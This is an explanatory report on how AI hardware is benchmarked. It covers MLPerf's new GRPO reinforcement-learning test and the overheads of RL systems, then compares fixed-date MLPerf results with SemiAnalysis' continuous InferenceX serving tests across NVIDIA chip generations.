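Reinforcement learning after pretraining now also takes a lot of computing power. Developers use it to improve a model's reasoning and its work as an agent. MLPerf's first suite included a reinforcement learning test in which a Go-playing model had to win half its games against a saved opponent. MLCommons dropped that test after v2.1 in 2022 and had no replacement until v6.1 added one using Qwen3.5 397B.

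The new test uses GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a score r. The method then works out how much better or worse an answer is than the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so the update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

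NVIDIA submitted results with two programs for generating answers, vLLM and its own TensorRT-LLM. After an update, the system must also send the new parameters to the copies of the model that generate the answers, and 397 billion parameters occupy 397 gigabytes even at 8 bits each.

AMD classifies reinforcement learning systems by whether they finish generating answers before training on them or overlap the two steps, and by whether they run both steps on the same GPUs or on separate groups. In the simplest arrangement, training can't start until the longest answer in the batch is finished. Overlapping the steps avoids this wait, but some answers then come from an older version of the model. Developers limit how old that version can be, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap*.

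A model being trained as an agent must also act in an environment, such as a small virtual machine that runs its code. SemiAnalysis counts the time to start these machines among the major overheads, and a faster accelerator does not reduce it. If an agent run spent 30% of its time waiting for environments, Vera Rubin's 1.4-fold gain on the MLPerf test would shrink to 1.25-fold.

Mercor (2026) describes an example of such work, in which the same Qwen3.5 397B was trained to do office tasks. Training raised its success rate on 480 realistic tasks from 16% to 27%, and the company says little of this research is public because environments are costly and attempts are long. In NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5*, a ready-made GRPO recipe for the model uses 256 GPUs and allows 8,192 new tokens per answer, whereas the Vera Rubin and GB300 systems in the 1.4-fold comparison had 64 GPUs each. The MLPerf result is the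 best standard measurement available for this stage, but it applies most safely to jobs in which the model answers in one go and scoring is quick.

### Continuous tests of serving

A serving benchmark becomes outdated faster than a training benchmark because companies constantly update their serving software. SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX (later renamed InferenceX) in October 2025 to address this problem. Automated jobs rerun its tests on many types of chip, as often as every night, using current versions of public serving software. Each test varies the number of simultaneous users and plots throughput per GPU against the speed each user gets. The code and settings are public.

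SemiAnalysis' main complaint about benchmarks with fixed dates is that the results go stale, and MLPerf's own results support this. The GB300's rate on DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario rose 2.77-fold between v5.1 and v6.0, so for half a year the official figure fell further and further behind what the chip could do. SemiAnalysis also objects to entries tuned for a benchmark with settings that few customers would use. A continuous test can also add new models sooner. SemiAnalysis had figures for Kimi K3 in August 2026, about three months before MLPerf Endpoints v1.0. Endpoints answers part of this criticism with rolling submissions and its own throughput curves.

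Continuous testing also has weaknesses. One firm chooses the models, settings and software, and unlike in MLPerf, rivals have no formal right to inspect each other's results before publication. Chip makers and cloud companies lend machines, and the chip makers' engineers help with the settings, so the results are not fully independent of the vendors. The first version used random text of fixed lengths. A system cannot save work on random text by reusing earlier calculations, and a mixture-of-experts model may route it differently from real questions. The results change from week to week, so a quoted figure means little without its date and software version.

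For an analyst of hardware progress, what matters is whether the two kinds of test find the same gap between generations. Published figures range widely:

| Newer and older chip | Test | Gain per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| B300 over B200 | SemiAnalysis, Qwen3.5 397B in FP8 | 1.00 |
| GB300 over B200 | Inference v6.0, DeepSeek-R1 server (Nebius) | 1.25 |
| Vera Rubin over GB300 | Inference v6.1 (HardverFokusz) | 1.95 |
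| Vera Rubin over GB300 | Inference v6.1, highest gain (NVIDIA) | 3.7 |
| Vera Rubin over GB200 | Agent test (vLLM) | 7.8 |
| Vera Rubin over GB300 | Endpoints v1.0, Kimi K3 | 28 |

The number format may explain why the independent test and MLPerf appear to disagree in the first two rows, since a test in FP8 doesn't use Blackwell Ultra's faster 4-bit arithmetic. The four Vera Rubin figures differ even though three of them come from MLPerf benchmarks, which suggests that the workload and the required response speed matter more than who ran the test. Koparkar gives no comparable ratio for the AgentX and AgentPerf benchmarks.

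No pair in the table uses the same model, format and response speed in both MLPerf and an independent test, so the published figures can't show whether the two agree. An analyst could check by comparing both chips' InferenceX results from the same night at the speed per user that an MLPerf limit implies. For DeepSeek-R1, that speed is 12.5 tokens per second in the server scenario and 67 in the interactive one. Even then, InferenceX would show typical speeds, while MLPerf requires 99% of requests to meet the limit, so a difference of 10% or 20% between the chips' performance ratios in the two benchmarks would not be a concern.
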